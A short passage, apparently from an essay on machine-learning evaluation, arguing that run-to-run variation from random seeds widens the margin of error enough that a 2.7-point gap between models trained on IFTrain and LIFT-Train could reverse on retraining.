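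Finally, psychologists test a teaching method on more than one pupil, and models can also differ between runs of the same training. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes earlier experiments in which repeated runs all scored above 99% on a familiar test, but from nearly 0% to over 90% on an unfamiliar one. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), scores on one language task had a standard deviation of about four points across five runs (a variance of 18.2).

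*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that retraining with different seeds produced about twice as much variation as the sampling error researchers usually report. If the same were true of Goldstein's comparison on AdvancedIF, the margin of error would grow from about 3.4 points to √(3.4² + 6.8²), or 7.6. The copies trained on IFTrain and LIFT-Train differed by only 2.7 points, so another run of each could easily reverse their order.
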